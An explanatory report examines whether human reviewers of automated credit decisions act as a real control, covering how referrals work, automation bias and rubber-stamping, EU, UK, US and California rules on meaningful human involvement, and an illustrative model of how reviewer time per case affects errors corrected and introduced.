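# Whether human review of automated credit decisions works as a control

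## How an automated credit decision reaches a human reviewer

In automated credit decisioning, software called a decision engine approves or declines applications for loans, credit cards and other borrowing. The engine combines a credit score with the lender's policy rules and cut-offs. It decides most applications for unsecured credit by itself and sends others to a human reviewer, who may be an underwriter, a loan officer or a risk analyst. An application sent to a reviewer is a referral, and the referral rate is the share of all applications that are referred.

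Lenders rely on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes. Whether reviewers can do this depends first on which applications reach them and how much the software has already decided by then.

### From the form to a result

Dana, an invented applicant, asks a bank for an unsecured loan of $12,000. Dana lists income, employer and housing costs on the application form. The bank adds a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and repayments. Banks usually combine these two sources, according to *Retail Lending*, a handbook booklet for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States.

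Some of the data the engine uses are estimates. Bureau reports list debts reliably but do not always show the monthly payment, so most banks estimate it with a rule, for example 1.5 to 2.5 percent of the balance. If Dana owes $10,000 on credit cards, the assumed payment is between $150 and $250 a month. On a monthly income of $4,000, that $100 difference changes Dana's ratio of debt payments to income by 2.5 percentage points. Data entry errors can also occur at this stage. A clerk may record two weeks' pay as a month's, and the engine will use that figure unless someone checks it against a payslip.

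The application next gets a score, a number that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The engine then applies policy rules, such as a minimum income or a ceiling on debt payments. Failing some of these rules is enough for a decline, whatever the score. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's interpretation of the US rules on credit notices, gives bankruptcy and a bad history with the same lender as examples.

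The engine has to combine these results into one. Turnkey Lender's *Set-Up the Decision Engine* describes an engine that takes the worst result, so a single "reject" overrides any number of "refers". Under that design, no reviewer sees an application that triggers a reject rule, even if other rules referred it for review. If mistyped income triggered the reject rule, the applicant is turned down without a reviewer having a chance to catch the error.

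Suppose no such rule applies to Dana. The bank approves applicants who score 700 or above, declines those who score below 640, and refers the rest to a reviewer. Dana scores 668, so the application goes to a reviewer.

Automated decision engines often attach a recommendation to the cases they refer to staff. The OCC lists four results: automatic approval, automatic decline, recommended approval and recommended decline. The two recommendations generally go to bank staff. Most unsecured applications never reach them, because the criteria are mainly past credit performance, income and loan amount, which software handles easily. Secured loans usually still require some manual work, since someone has to consider the collateral. Many managers prefer to automate as much as possible to save money, and the OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) repeats that description without change.

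The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that insures mortgages, runs almost all of its applications through a scorecard with only two results. According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, "Accept" means that the FHA will generally insure the loan without manual underwriting, and "Refer" means that a qualified underwriter must assess it. There is no automatic decline, and the lender may not accept or deny a loan on the scorecard's assessment alone.

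### Why the engine refers a case

The most obvious reason for sending an application to a human reviewer is a score near the cut-off. The CFPB calls the zone between pass and fail a "gray band". In *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of views on mortgage scoring from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the economist Stanley Longhofer described applications as falling into Yes, No and Maybe groups. Longhofer thought that scoring models would shrink the Maybe group by weighing ordinary trade-offs better than people do. Underwriters would still review cases with missing information or with circumstances too rare for a model to have learned from. Longhofer's example was a run of late payments caused by a documented illness from which the applicant had since recovered.

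Conflicting data can also lead to human review. In a 2013 letter, HUD named inaccurate credit reporting as one ground for moving a loan from "Accept" to manual review. The 2015 handbook text reproduced in ACES's *II.A.4.b. Credit Requirements (TOTAL)* (2015) also required an underwriter who found that the file contradicted the credit report to obtain a new report and put the loan through automated scoring again. Missing data do not always send an application to a reviewer, because a US lender may decline it as incomplete or ask the applicant for the missing information.

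A fraud flag concerns whether the applicant and the documents are genuine, which a good credit score cannot establish. Large loans go to a person because many banks tie approval authority to loan size, so a junior officer can approve loans up to a limit and a senior officer or committee decides above it. Policy exceptions go through the same hierarchy. If an applicant with an excellent score wants a longer term than the policy allows, someone with enough authority has to agree to it.

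Rules can also miss cases that should be reviewed. The OCC gives the example of a 72-month car loan for 110 percent of the car's value to a borrower with weak credit and unverified income. Each feature may fall within policy while the combination is too risky. An engine that only checks each feature separately would approve the loan.

Referrals are not a representative sample of applications, because they include many of the cases where the score or the data is least helpful. An engine that is right 97 percent of the time overall may do much worse on them.

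### Four points at which a person can act

In an open referral, such as Dana's, the engine gives no recommendation, and the bank makes no decision until the reviewer does. When the engine does give a recommendation, the reviewer either confirms it or departs from it. Both kinds of review happen before the applicant hears anything, so either can prevent a wrong decision if the reviewer has the authority to change the result.

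A reviewer who sees the system's proposed answer may follow it even when the available evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a German research institute's account of interviews about bank lending, warns that employees who do not understand the system may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much. Automation bias probably affects open referrals too, since a reviewer who can see a score of 642 may treat it as a decision.

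Reconsidering a decline after a complaint cannot prevent the error, but it can reverse it if the applicant has not yet gone elsewhere. It will hardly ever uncover a wrong approval, because people do not complain about getting a loan. It also relies on the applicant to suspect a mistake, and the decline notice may not help much. The CFPB requires lenders to state their reasons accurately but not to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. Someone whose income the bank mistyped could learn that income was the problem but not which figure the bank had used.

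Some lenders reopen declines without waiting for a complaint. In a collection from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank said that a committee at the bank met weekly to review again every denied mortgage application from a minority applicant. Such a review prevents errors if it happens before the notice goes out, and otherwise only repairs them. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, an advocacy coalition, complained in the same collection that second reviews could seem "more theoretical than real" and merely affirm the first denial. Stein gave no figures, but the complaint is an early description of rubber-stamping.

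An auditor samples finished decisions and counts the defects. The audit helps the applicants in the sample only if the lender goes back to them, but it can lead the lender to correct a rule or retrain a reviewer. It can also find errors that no referral would expose. The OCC's *Fair Lending* tells examiners to select 50 denied applicants from a legally protected group who scored just below the cut-off, and 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored just above it. The examiners then check whether the bank recorded both groups' qualifications in the same way and gave both the same help. They are looking for unequal treatment before scoring, which a reviewer who sees only the finished score would be unlikely to notice.

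### The two lending errors

A lender can approve a borrower who then defaults, or decline an applicant who would have repaid. The first error shows up in the accounts, but lenders have to judge approvals in groups because any single default is weak evidence of a bad decision. If a bank approves 100 borrowers who each have a 4 percent chance of default, about four will default, and the bank may have been right to approve them all.

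The second error leaves almost no trace, because a declined applicant has no loan to repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a paper on training and evaluating credit scores, sets out the problem formally. Let *X* be the applicant's recorded attributes, *y* the repayment outcome, and *a* a marker that equals 1 if the lender observes the outcome and 0 if it does not. If acceptance depends only on what is in the data, then

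P(*a* | *X*, *y*) = P(*a* | *X*),

and the lender can learn something about declined applicants from accepted ones with similar attributes, at least where it has accepted some. If acceptance also depends on unrecorded facts that bear on repayment, the equation fails. Accepted and declined applicants with the same *X* are then different kinds of borrower.

Human review can cause this. The paper's example is an applicant with a County Court Judgment (a British court order to pay a debt) whom a lender rejects manually despite a passing score. Reviewers are there partly to use soft information, which is hard to put into data fields, such as the explanation for a gap in income. The better they use it, the less a lender can learn from accepted borrowers about the applicants whom reviewers rejected.

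A lender could find out whether declined applicants would have repaid by making loans to a random sample of applicants, including those it would normally decline. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls such a sample very costly, because many of the high-risk borrowers would not repay. Most lenders instead rely on statistical estimates about the people they declined. A few wrong declines can be identified without repayment data because the file shows the mistake. For example, the payslip may contradict the income field, or the bankruptcy may belong to somebody with a similar name.

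### Overrides, real challenge and rubber-stamping

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's. The OCC calls it high-side when the reviewer declines an applicant who met the required score and the other systematic criteria, and low-side when the reviewer approves one who did not. Low-side overrides are easier to check because the lender can see whether the loan performs. When a reviewer turns down a good applicant, there is no loan to observe, so the reviewer may never learn of the mistake.

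When a model refers an application to a reviewer without reaching a decision, there is nothing to override, as Longhofer pointed out about mortgages. A bank that counts the reviewer's approval of such an open referral as an override, or as agreement with the model, will get a meaningless override rate.

Even a correctly counted override rate is hard to interpret. Michael LaCour-Little, then at Wells Fargo Home Mortgage, told the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that frequent overrides may mean the score omits important risk factors and needs rebuilding. The OCC treats excessive overrides, and override reasons such as "other" or "miscellaneous", as signs of broad discretion that staff might use to discriminate. A very low rate could also have different causes: the scoring system may be excellent, or reviewers may have stopped checking its decisions.

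Real challenge means that the reviewer judges the evidence, can change the outcome, and disagrees more often when the system is wrong than when it is right. The last condition excludes a reviewer who overturns one case in ten at random. The nearest official term is "effective challenge" in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026. Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the organization to bring about change. These requirements are also sensible for people who review individual applications, but the guidance applies them to people who examine models. The guidance is also non-binding, and its definition of a model excludes simple rule-based software, which handles a good part of what a decision engine does. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 2011 guidance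 it replaces and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

Rubber-stamping is accepting the system's output without an examination that could have led to a different result. For example, the engine might recommend declining two applications because debt payments exceed 43 percent of income. One reviewer opens the payslips, adds up the debts again, gets 47 percent and agrees. Another agrees without opening anything, and in that file the bank has counted a car loan that the applicant paid off in the spring. For both applications, the log shows that the engine recommended a decline, the reviewer agreed, and the reason was a high debt-to-income ratio. The second review would be a rubber stamp even if the applicant still owed the car loan.

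### What it means for review to work

Review works as a control if it corrects more errors than it creates, at a tolerable cost and delay, and leaves evidence that it did. Reviewers can genuinely challenge recommendations and still fall short of this. Suppose they see 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. They correct 40 of the wrong ones, a detection rate of 40 percent, but also reverse 60 of the 900 right ones, which are wrongful overrides. These reviewers have some skill, since they are six times as likely to disagree with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. But the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 120, because right recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones.

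A plain count gives equal weight to a bad loan and a lost good customer. A lender may prefer to weigh them by money, and an applicant would probably weigh them differently. At 15 minutes a case, the 1,000 reviews also take 250 hours of staff time. US law limits how long a review can delay the decision, because the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

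Evidence is required because the two log entries are identical. If a lender stores only the reviewer's agreement, it cannot later show which of the two reviewers it employed.

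## What the law counts as human review

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, lenders have extra duties when software makes a credit decision without meaningful human involvement. A lender can avoid some of these duties by involving a person who does more than sign off the result. US federal law does not make this distinction for credit, but California's privacy rules do.

Human involvement usually means that a person takes part before the decision reaches the applicant, while human intervention means that a person looks at it again afterwards, normally because the applicant asked.

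### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A lender can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

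If Dana's bank were in Germany, Article 22 of the GDPR would cover an applicant whom the engine declined at 620 without human review. It might not cover Dana, whose score of 668 sent the application to a reviewer. That depends on what "solely" means in the phrase "based solely on automated processing", and the regulation does not define it.

The usual standard for human review comes from guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, adopted in 2017. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the group wanted human involvement to be meaningful, so Article 22 still applies if the reviewer merely rubber-stamps the scores. The guidelines also call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The group's successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed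 the guidelines in 2018, but they do not bind courts.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is known as the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit bureau involved. A lender had refused OQ, a consumer, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions about contracts.

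The data protection authority in Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It reasoned that the word "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The score also significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

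The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the information required for Article 22 decisions, and the bank generally could not supply that information because it did not have it.

After this judgment, a credit bureau cannot escape Article 22 just because someone at the bank makes the final decision. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how much weight the bank gives the score in practice. But the CJEU set no percentage for that weight, and it did not say what a reviewer must do to avoid drawing strongly on a score.

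A high refusal rate also would not show whether human review is real. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, its reviewers may have checked all 100 files or opened none. The score arguably plays what the judgment calls a "determining role" in both cases, although there is real review only if the reviewers checked the files.

The judgment concerned a bureau that sold scores to a separate lender. It did not decide what happens when a bank calculates its own score and gives it to its own reviewer, as Dana's bank does. Lenders with that arrangement still have to rely mainly on the 2017 guidelines.

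The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody objects. Rijo reports that the European Commission later tried to change this reading. Breaches can lead to large fines. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and had not told drivers enough about it. Uber has appealed. Because the Dutch authority found these decisions fully automated, the case is little help in working out how much a reviewer has to do.

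### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses human review through rules on how the software is designed and used. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, it puts stricter duties on providers, which develop or supply a system, and deployers, which use it. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk system. A bank that builds its own scoring model can be both a provider and a deployer.

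These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for creditworthiness systems, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that this date applies to both providers and deployers.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), this means the overseers should understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely.

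Article 26, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires deployers such as lenders to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A reviewer could argue that support includes enough time to read the file. But the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it does not mention caseloads.

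The Act sets no minimum number of reviewers for credit decisions, though it does for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance. Two competent people must generally verify a match from such a system separately before anyone acts on it.

Legal responsibility for automation bias also does not match the ability to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) found that the Act divides this responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers, and that the duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce. In lending, a software vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how many files a reviewer must finish each day.

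The Digital Omnibus rewrote the general duty on staff knowledge but did not amend Article 14 or Article 26. Under the text on EUR-Lex, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26's requirement that overseers be competent is therefore stricter than the general duty.

The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act may not cover a simple minimum-income rule in a decision engine, even when it covers the score used alongside it. Legal 500 explains that systems already in use before December 2027 are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a scoring model in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore keep using it without meeting these oversight duties.

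### The right to ask for a person

Directive (EU) 2023/2225, the EU's new law on consumer credit, lets a declined applicant demand a review, a right that Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not give. Under Article 18 of the directive, if a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request human intervention from the lender. The consumer can then obtain an explanation, express a view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

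The word "involves" makes this right broader than the one in the GDPR. A lender cannot refuse the request on the grounds that a reviewer took part the first time. Dana would have the right even after an open referral, if software had done part of the assessment.

The directive required member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, including many interest-free and buy-now-pay-later agreements that earlier EU rules left out. It does not cover loans secured on a home or loans to businesses.

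Article 18 does not specify how thorough the review must be. If a bank declined someone after recording two weeks' pay as a month's, a reviewer would find the mistake only by comparing the income field with the payslip. A reviewer who only reread the engine's output would see the same low income and probably reach the same result. The applicant could point out the error if the explanation was detailed enough to reveal it.

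### The United Kingdom's definition

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026) describes the change as a move from prohibiting automated decisions, with limited exceptions, to permitting them with safeguards. A lender must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations and challenge the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

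Unlike the EU regulation, Article 22A also defines a solely automated decision, as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22D allows the government to specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, says that a reviewer should:

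- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks; and
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. A lender whose auditor samples 50 finished files, for example, could not describe its other decisions as human ones.

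The review must also come before the lender applies the decision. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayment history, with no human review unless a customer complains. The ICO treats those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement. It also does not count the work of people who design the system or only enter the data, so the clerk who types Dana's income into the form is not a reviewer, even though a typing error could determine the result.

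Lenders must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as credit scoring does. The ICO is concerned that a complex profile can be hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge. On that reasoning, a reviewer who sees only a score of 668 would have a weaker claim to meaningful involvement than one who also sees which debts and late payments lowered it.

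The draft is less clear about policy rules and does not settle whether software that applies one is making a decision. The ICO says software does not make a decision if it only applies a simple rule a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A lender might argue that automatically declining everyone with a recent bankruptcy is the same kind of rule. An applicant could reply that the lender is evaluating personal information to judge risk, and that the ICO lists the automatic refusal of online credit among its examples of significant effects.

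The guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO had indicated a final version would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

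The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment published alongside the guidance, reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In a government survey of organisations using AI, 84 percent said they checked automated outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking, and 2 percent reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and cover AI in general, much of which makes no decisions about people. The survey does not show how often the checking found a mistake.

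The assessment also cites a 2024 Bank of England survey of financial firms, in which 55 percent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. These figures are weak evidence that people remain involved almost everywhere, because they depend on how firms label their own systems. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO found many employers saying their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, when in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement.

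The ICO considered writing more detailed guidance on which degrees of human involvement are meaningful. This option also included a review of technical and organisational measures. The ICO rejected it because it would be difficult to deliver and could burden both the ICO and the organisations it regulates. Lenders will therefore have to judge for themselves when a review is too quick to be meaningful.

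### The United States

Federal credit law gives a declined applicant no general right to have a person review the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to the reasons for the denial. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute inaccurate information in their credit reports, but correcting a report does not require the lender to reconsider the loan. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, distinguishes statistically sound scoring systems from "judgmental" ones and permits both.

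Particular programmes can be stricter. The FHA does not allow a lender to deny a mortgage on the scorecard's assessment alone, so an underwriter must review the application before the lender denies it. This rule is a condition of the FHA's mortgage insurance and does not apply to ordinary personal loans or credit cards.

Bank supervisors have mostly treated overrides as information about the model. The 2011 guidance on model risk described them as a sign that a model was not working as intended or had limitations. It told banks to record the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases performed. If overrides consistently improved the results, the model probably needed rebuilding. This tracking comes closer to testing whether review works than anything in the European rules.

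However, the regulators have withdrawn that guidance, and its replacement sets no standard for the underwriter who handles Dana's application. The OCC's concern about vague override reasons does apply to individual decisions, but it supports limiting reviewers' discretion, whereas the European rules require reviewers to have some.

California's definition is closer to the British one. According to Rijo, duties under the state's rules on automated decision-making technology begin on 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

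The rules list lending among the significant decisions they cover, but they will not apply to many loans. California's privacy statute exempts personal information subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs how financial institutions handle customer data, and much of the activity that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. The rules would therefore largely not apply to an ordinary application for a personal loan from a bank. They are more likely to cover a sole trader's application for a business loan, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act protects only people who obtain financial products for personal or household purposes.

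### The regimes side by side

The table compares what each set of rules requires of a reviewer. The GDPR entries include the 2017 guidelines, and the UK entries include the ICO's draft.

| Rules | Authority | Competence | Information | Timing | Workload limit | Proof that review changes outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | To change the decision | Required | All relevant data | Before the decision, or on request after an automated one | None | None |
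| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | To disregard, override or reverse the output | Competence and training | Enough to interpret the output and know the system's limits | While the system is in use | None | None |
| Directive (EU) 2023/2225 | Lender must review the decision on request | No specific test for the reviewer | Must include the applicant's view, if given | After the assessment, on request | None | None |
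| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Training and qualifications | Relevant data and factors | Before the lender applies the decision, or on request after an automated one | None | None, though the lender should record the involvement |
| US federal credit law | No general rule | No general rule | No general rule | No general right to review | None | None |
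| California | To make or change the decision | Ability to interpret and use the output | Output and other relevant information | Before the decision | None | None |

The ICO comes closest to judging review by its results, because it wants review to happen at a point that ensures "actual impact on the outcome". In context, this seems to mean that the reviewer must have a chance to affect the decision. A reviewer who examined 100 sound recommendations and agreed with all of them would presumably pass.

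### A trained reviewer with three minutes

Sam, an invented underwriter, has ten years' experience. The bank trains Sam on the scoring model every year and lets Sam reverse any recommendation without asking a manager. It also gives Sam 140 files to finish in a seven-hour day, which leaves three minutes for each file.

Three minutes may be enough for some files. If the engine referred an application only because the income on the form differs from the income on the payslip, Sam can open the payslip, correct the figure and decide. If a file contains two years of accounts from a self-employed applicant, six months of bank statements and a disputed debt, Sam could read the score and the recommendation in that time, but not the evidence.

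Sam passes every test of authority and training for both files, but doesn't have time to use some of the information in the longer one. Under the 2017 EU guidelines, Sam should consider all the relevant data, and the ICO's draft has a similar criterion. California's requirement to "review and analyze" would raise the same problem if the loan fell within its rules. A regulator could fairly conclude that Sam's review of the longer file was token, even though no rule says that three minutes is too short.

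The AI Act would give the regulator a weaker case. Sam has the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires, so the regulator would have to argue that the "necessary support" it also requires includes time. If the self-employed applicant wanted a loan for household purposes and asked for a review under the consumer credit directive, Article 18 would not expressly stop the bank from giving the file to another reviewer for another three minutes. US federal law has no general test of human review that Sam would have to pass.

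A regulator would also need to find out what Sam did, and a log entry recording only agreement would not show that. In its draft, the ICO advises recording how a person was involved. This would help if the record listed the documents Sam read, but the draft does not go into that detail.

Giving reviewers more time would probably fix the legal problem, but it wouldn't show that the review works. The reviewers in the earlier example spent 15 minutes on each case and still introduced more errors than they corrected. If they were trained, read the files and had the authority to change the result, their decisions would count as human under all of these definitions.

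## How referral volume affects the errors that reviewers catch

Sam has only three minutes for each file because the bank refers so many. The lender largely controls that number by setting the referral band, the range of scores for which the engine sends a file to a person. Widening the band puts more of the engine's mistakes in front of reviewers, but it leaves them less time to find each one unless the lender also hires more reviewers.

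### Minutes per case and net benefit

If a lender has *M* minutes of reviewers' time in a week and refers *N* applications, each application gets, on average,

*t* = *M* / *N* minutes.

Suppose that the engine attaches a recommendation to every referral and that *E* of these recommendations are wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of these (the detection rate) and reverse a share *w* of the right ones (the wrongful override rate). Both rates may change with the time per case. The net benefit of review is the number of errors that reviewers correct minus the number they introduce:

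*B* = *E* × *d*(*t*) − (*N* − *E*) × *w*(*t*).

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications a week. Its eight reviewers work 35 hours each, or 16,800 minutes in total. The lender is choosing between a narrow band that refers 500 applications and a wide one that refers 2,000.

Errors become rarer among referred applications as the referral band widens, because a reasonably good score is least reliable near the cut-off. For example, the 500 applications closest to the cut-off might include 100 wrong recommendations, or one in five, while the next 1,500 include only 60 more, or one in 25.

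For the detection rate, assume

*d*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/15).

Under this formula, a reviewer catches 63 percent of errors in 15 minutes and 86 percent in 30, so the second 15 minutes add much less than the first. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a curve of the same shape in a mathematical model of people checking AI output. That model also includes errors that no amount of checking will reveal. Bartolucci and Vivo assumed the curve's shape without measuring it, and the 15-minute figure used here is also made up.

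Finally, assume that reviewers reverse 2 percent of correct recommendations when they have half an hour and 5 percent when they have eight minutes, because a hurried reader is more likely to misread a document.

| | Narrow band | Wide band |
|---|---|---|
| Applications referred | 500 | 2,000 |
| Minutes per case | 33.6 | 8.4 |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 160 |
| Detection rate | 89% | 43% |
| Errors corrected | 89 | 69 |
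| Right recommendations | 400 | 1,840 |
| Wrongful override rate | 2% | 5% |
| Errors introduced | 8 | 92 |
| Net benefit | +81 | −23 |

Reviewers correct fewer errors in the wide band, even though it contains more. They catch 26 of the 60 errors that widening adds, but only 43 of the original 100, down from 89 in the narrow band. They also wrongly override 92 correct recommendations, more than the 69 errors they correct, so the lender would have done better to accept all 2,000 recommendations unread. The narrow band would still be the better choice if correcting an error mattered more than avoiding a wrongful override, because it leads to more corrections and fewer wrongful overrides.

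The same formula shows which cases are worth reading. If a recommendation has probability *p* of being wrong, review helps on average only when *p* × *d* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *w*, which means

*p* > *w* / (*d* + *w*).

The threshold is an error rate of about 2 percent when reviewers have 33.6 minutes per case, and about 10 percent when they have 8.4 minutes. The 1,500 added cases have an error rate of 4 percent, so they are worth reviewing only if reviewers have the longer time for each case.

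The lender may not notice any of this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors grow with volume. The invented lender's log would show 161 overrides with the wide band, instead of 97. A manager who took overrides as a sign of real challenge would wrongly conclude that the wide band had improved review.

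Some evidence from outside lending supports the link between time and quality. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Under the same pressure, bank reviewers would probably agree with the engine more often, and the bank records covered later in the report offer evidence on whether they do.

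### When more referrals help

The result depends on the invented numbers, and some changes to them reverse it.

| Assumption changed | Net benefit, 500 referrals | Net benefit, 2,000 referrals |
|---|---|---|
| None | +81 | −23 |
| Wrongful override rate stays at 2% | +81 | +32 |
| Reviewers make no wrongful overrides | +89 | +69 |
| Errors are five times quicker to find | +92 | +58 |
| Errors are five times quicker to find, and wrongful override rate stays at 2% | +92 | +113 |
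| Lender hires enough staff for 33.6 minutes per case | +81 | +106 |

Even if the reviewers never overturned a correct decision, they would still catch fewer errors with the wide band. The wide band works better when errors are quick to find and rushing does not lead reviewers to overturn correct decisions. Checking the income field against a payslip meets these conditions, but judging two years of a self-employed applicant's accounts does not.

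Hiring more reviewers also works, but it is expensive. Giving each of the 2,000 cases 33.6 minutes takes 32 reviewers instead of eight, for a net gain of 25 decisions a week, or about one per added reviewer.

A lender can also refer too few applications. If it refers only the 250 nearest the cut-off, and these contain 65 errors, reviewers would have 67 minutes for each application, correct 64 wrong decisions and overturn four correct ones. The net benefit would be about 61, compared with 81 for referring 500. The second half-hour on each file adds little, so reviewers would do more good by spending it on other files.

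The wide band could also do better if the added cases were nearly as error-prone as the original ones. To match the narrow band's +81 with nothing else changed, the 1,500 added cases would need about 279 errors instead of 60. This could happen if the score were a poor guide to which cases it is likely to get wrong. Accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its output and the other 29.6 percent.

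The arithmetic also depends on reviewers using the time they have. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, derives that a reviewer who overrates the system checks less and misses more, whatever the shape of the detection curve. An experiment found the same effect, although its reviewer was an AI model. Overtrust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later repairs. A loan officer who believes the engine is nearly always right may close a file after five minutes when the schedule allows 33.

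### Queues and deadlines

Weekly averages hide the order in which work arrives. Applications come in bunches and some files take much longer than others, so a queue forms even when reviewers have enough time overall. Bartolucci and Vivo apply a standard formula for the average wait before someone opens a file. For a single reviewer it is

*W* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *m*.

Here *m* is the average review time and *ρ* is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's working time that the cases fill. The term *c*² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average, so it is larger when files differ more in length. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random.

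Suppose only one senior underwriter has the authority to approve large loans. Reviews take 30 minutes on average, with *c*² equal to 1, so 14 cases would fill a seven-hour day. The average wait for a file is two working hours at 80 percent utilisation, four and a half hours at 90 percent, and 24.5 hours, or three and a half working days, at 98 percent. Only about one more case a day raises utilisation from 90 to 98 percent.

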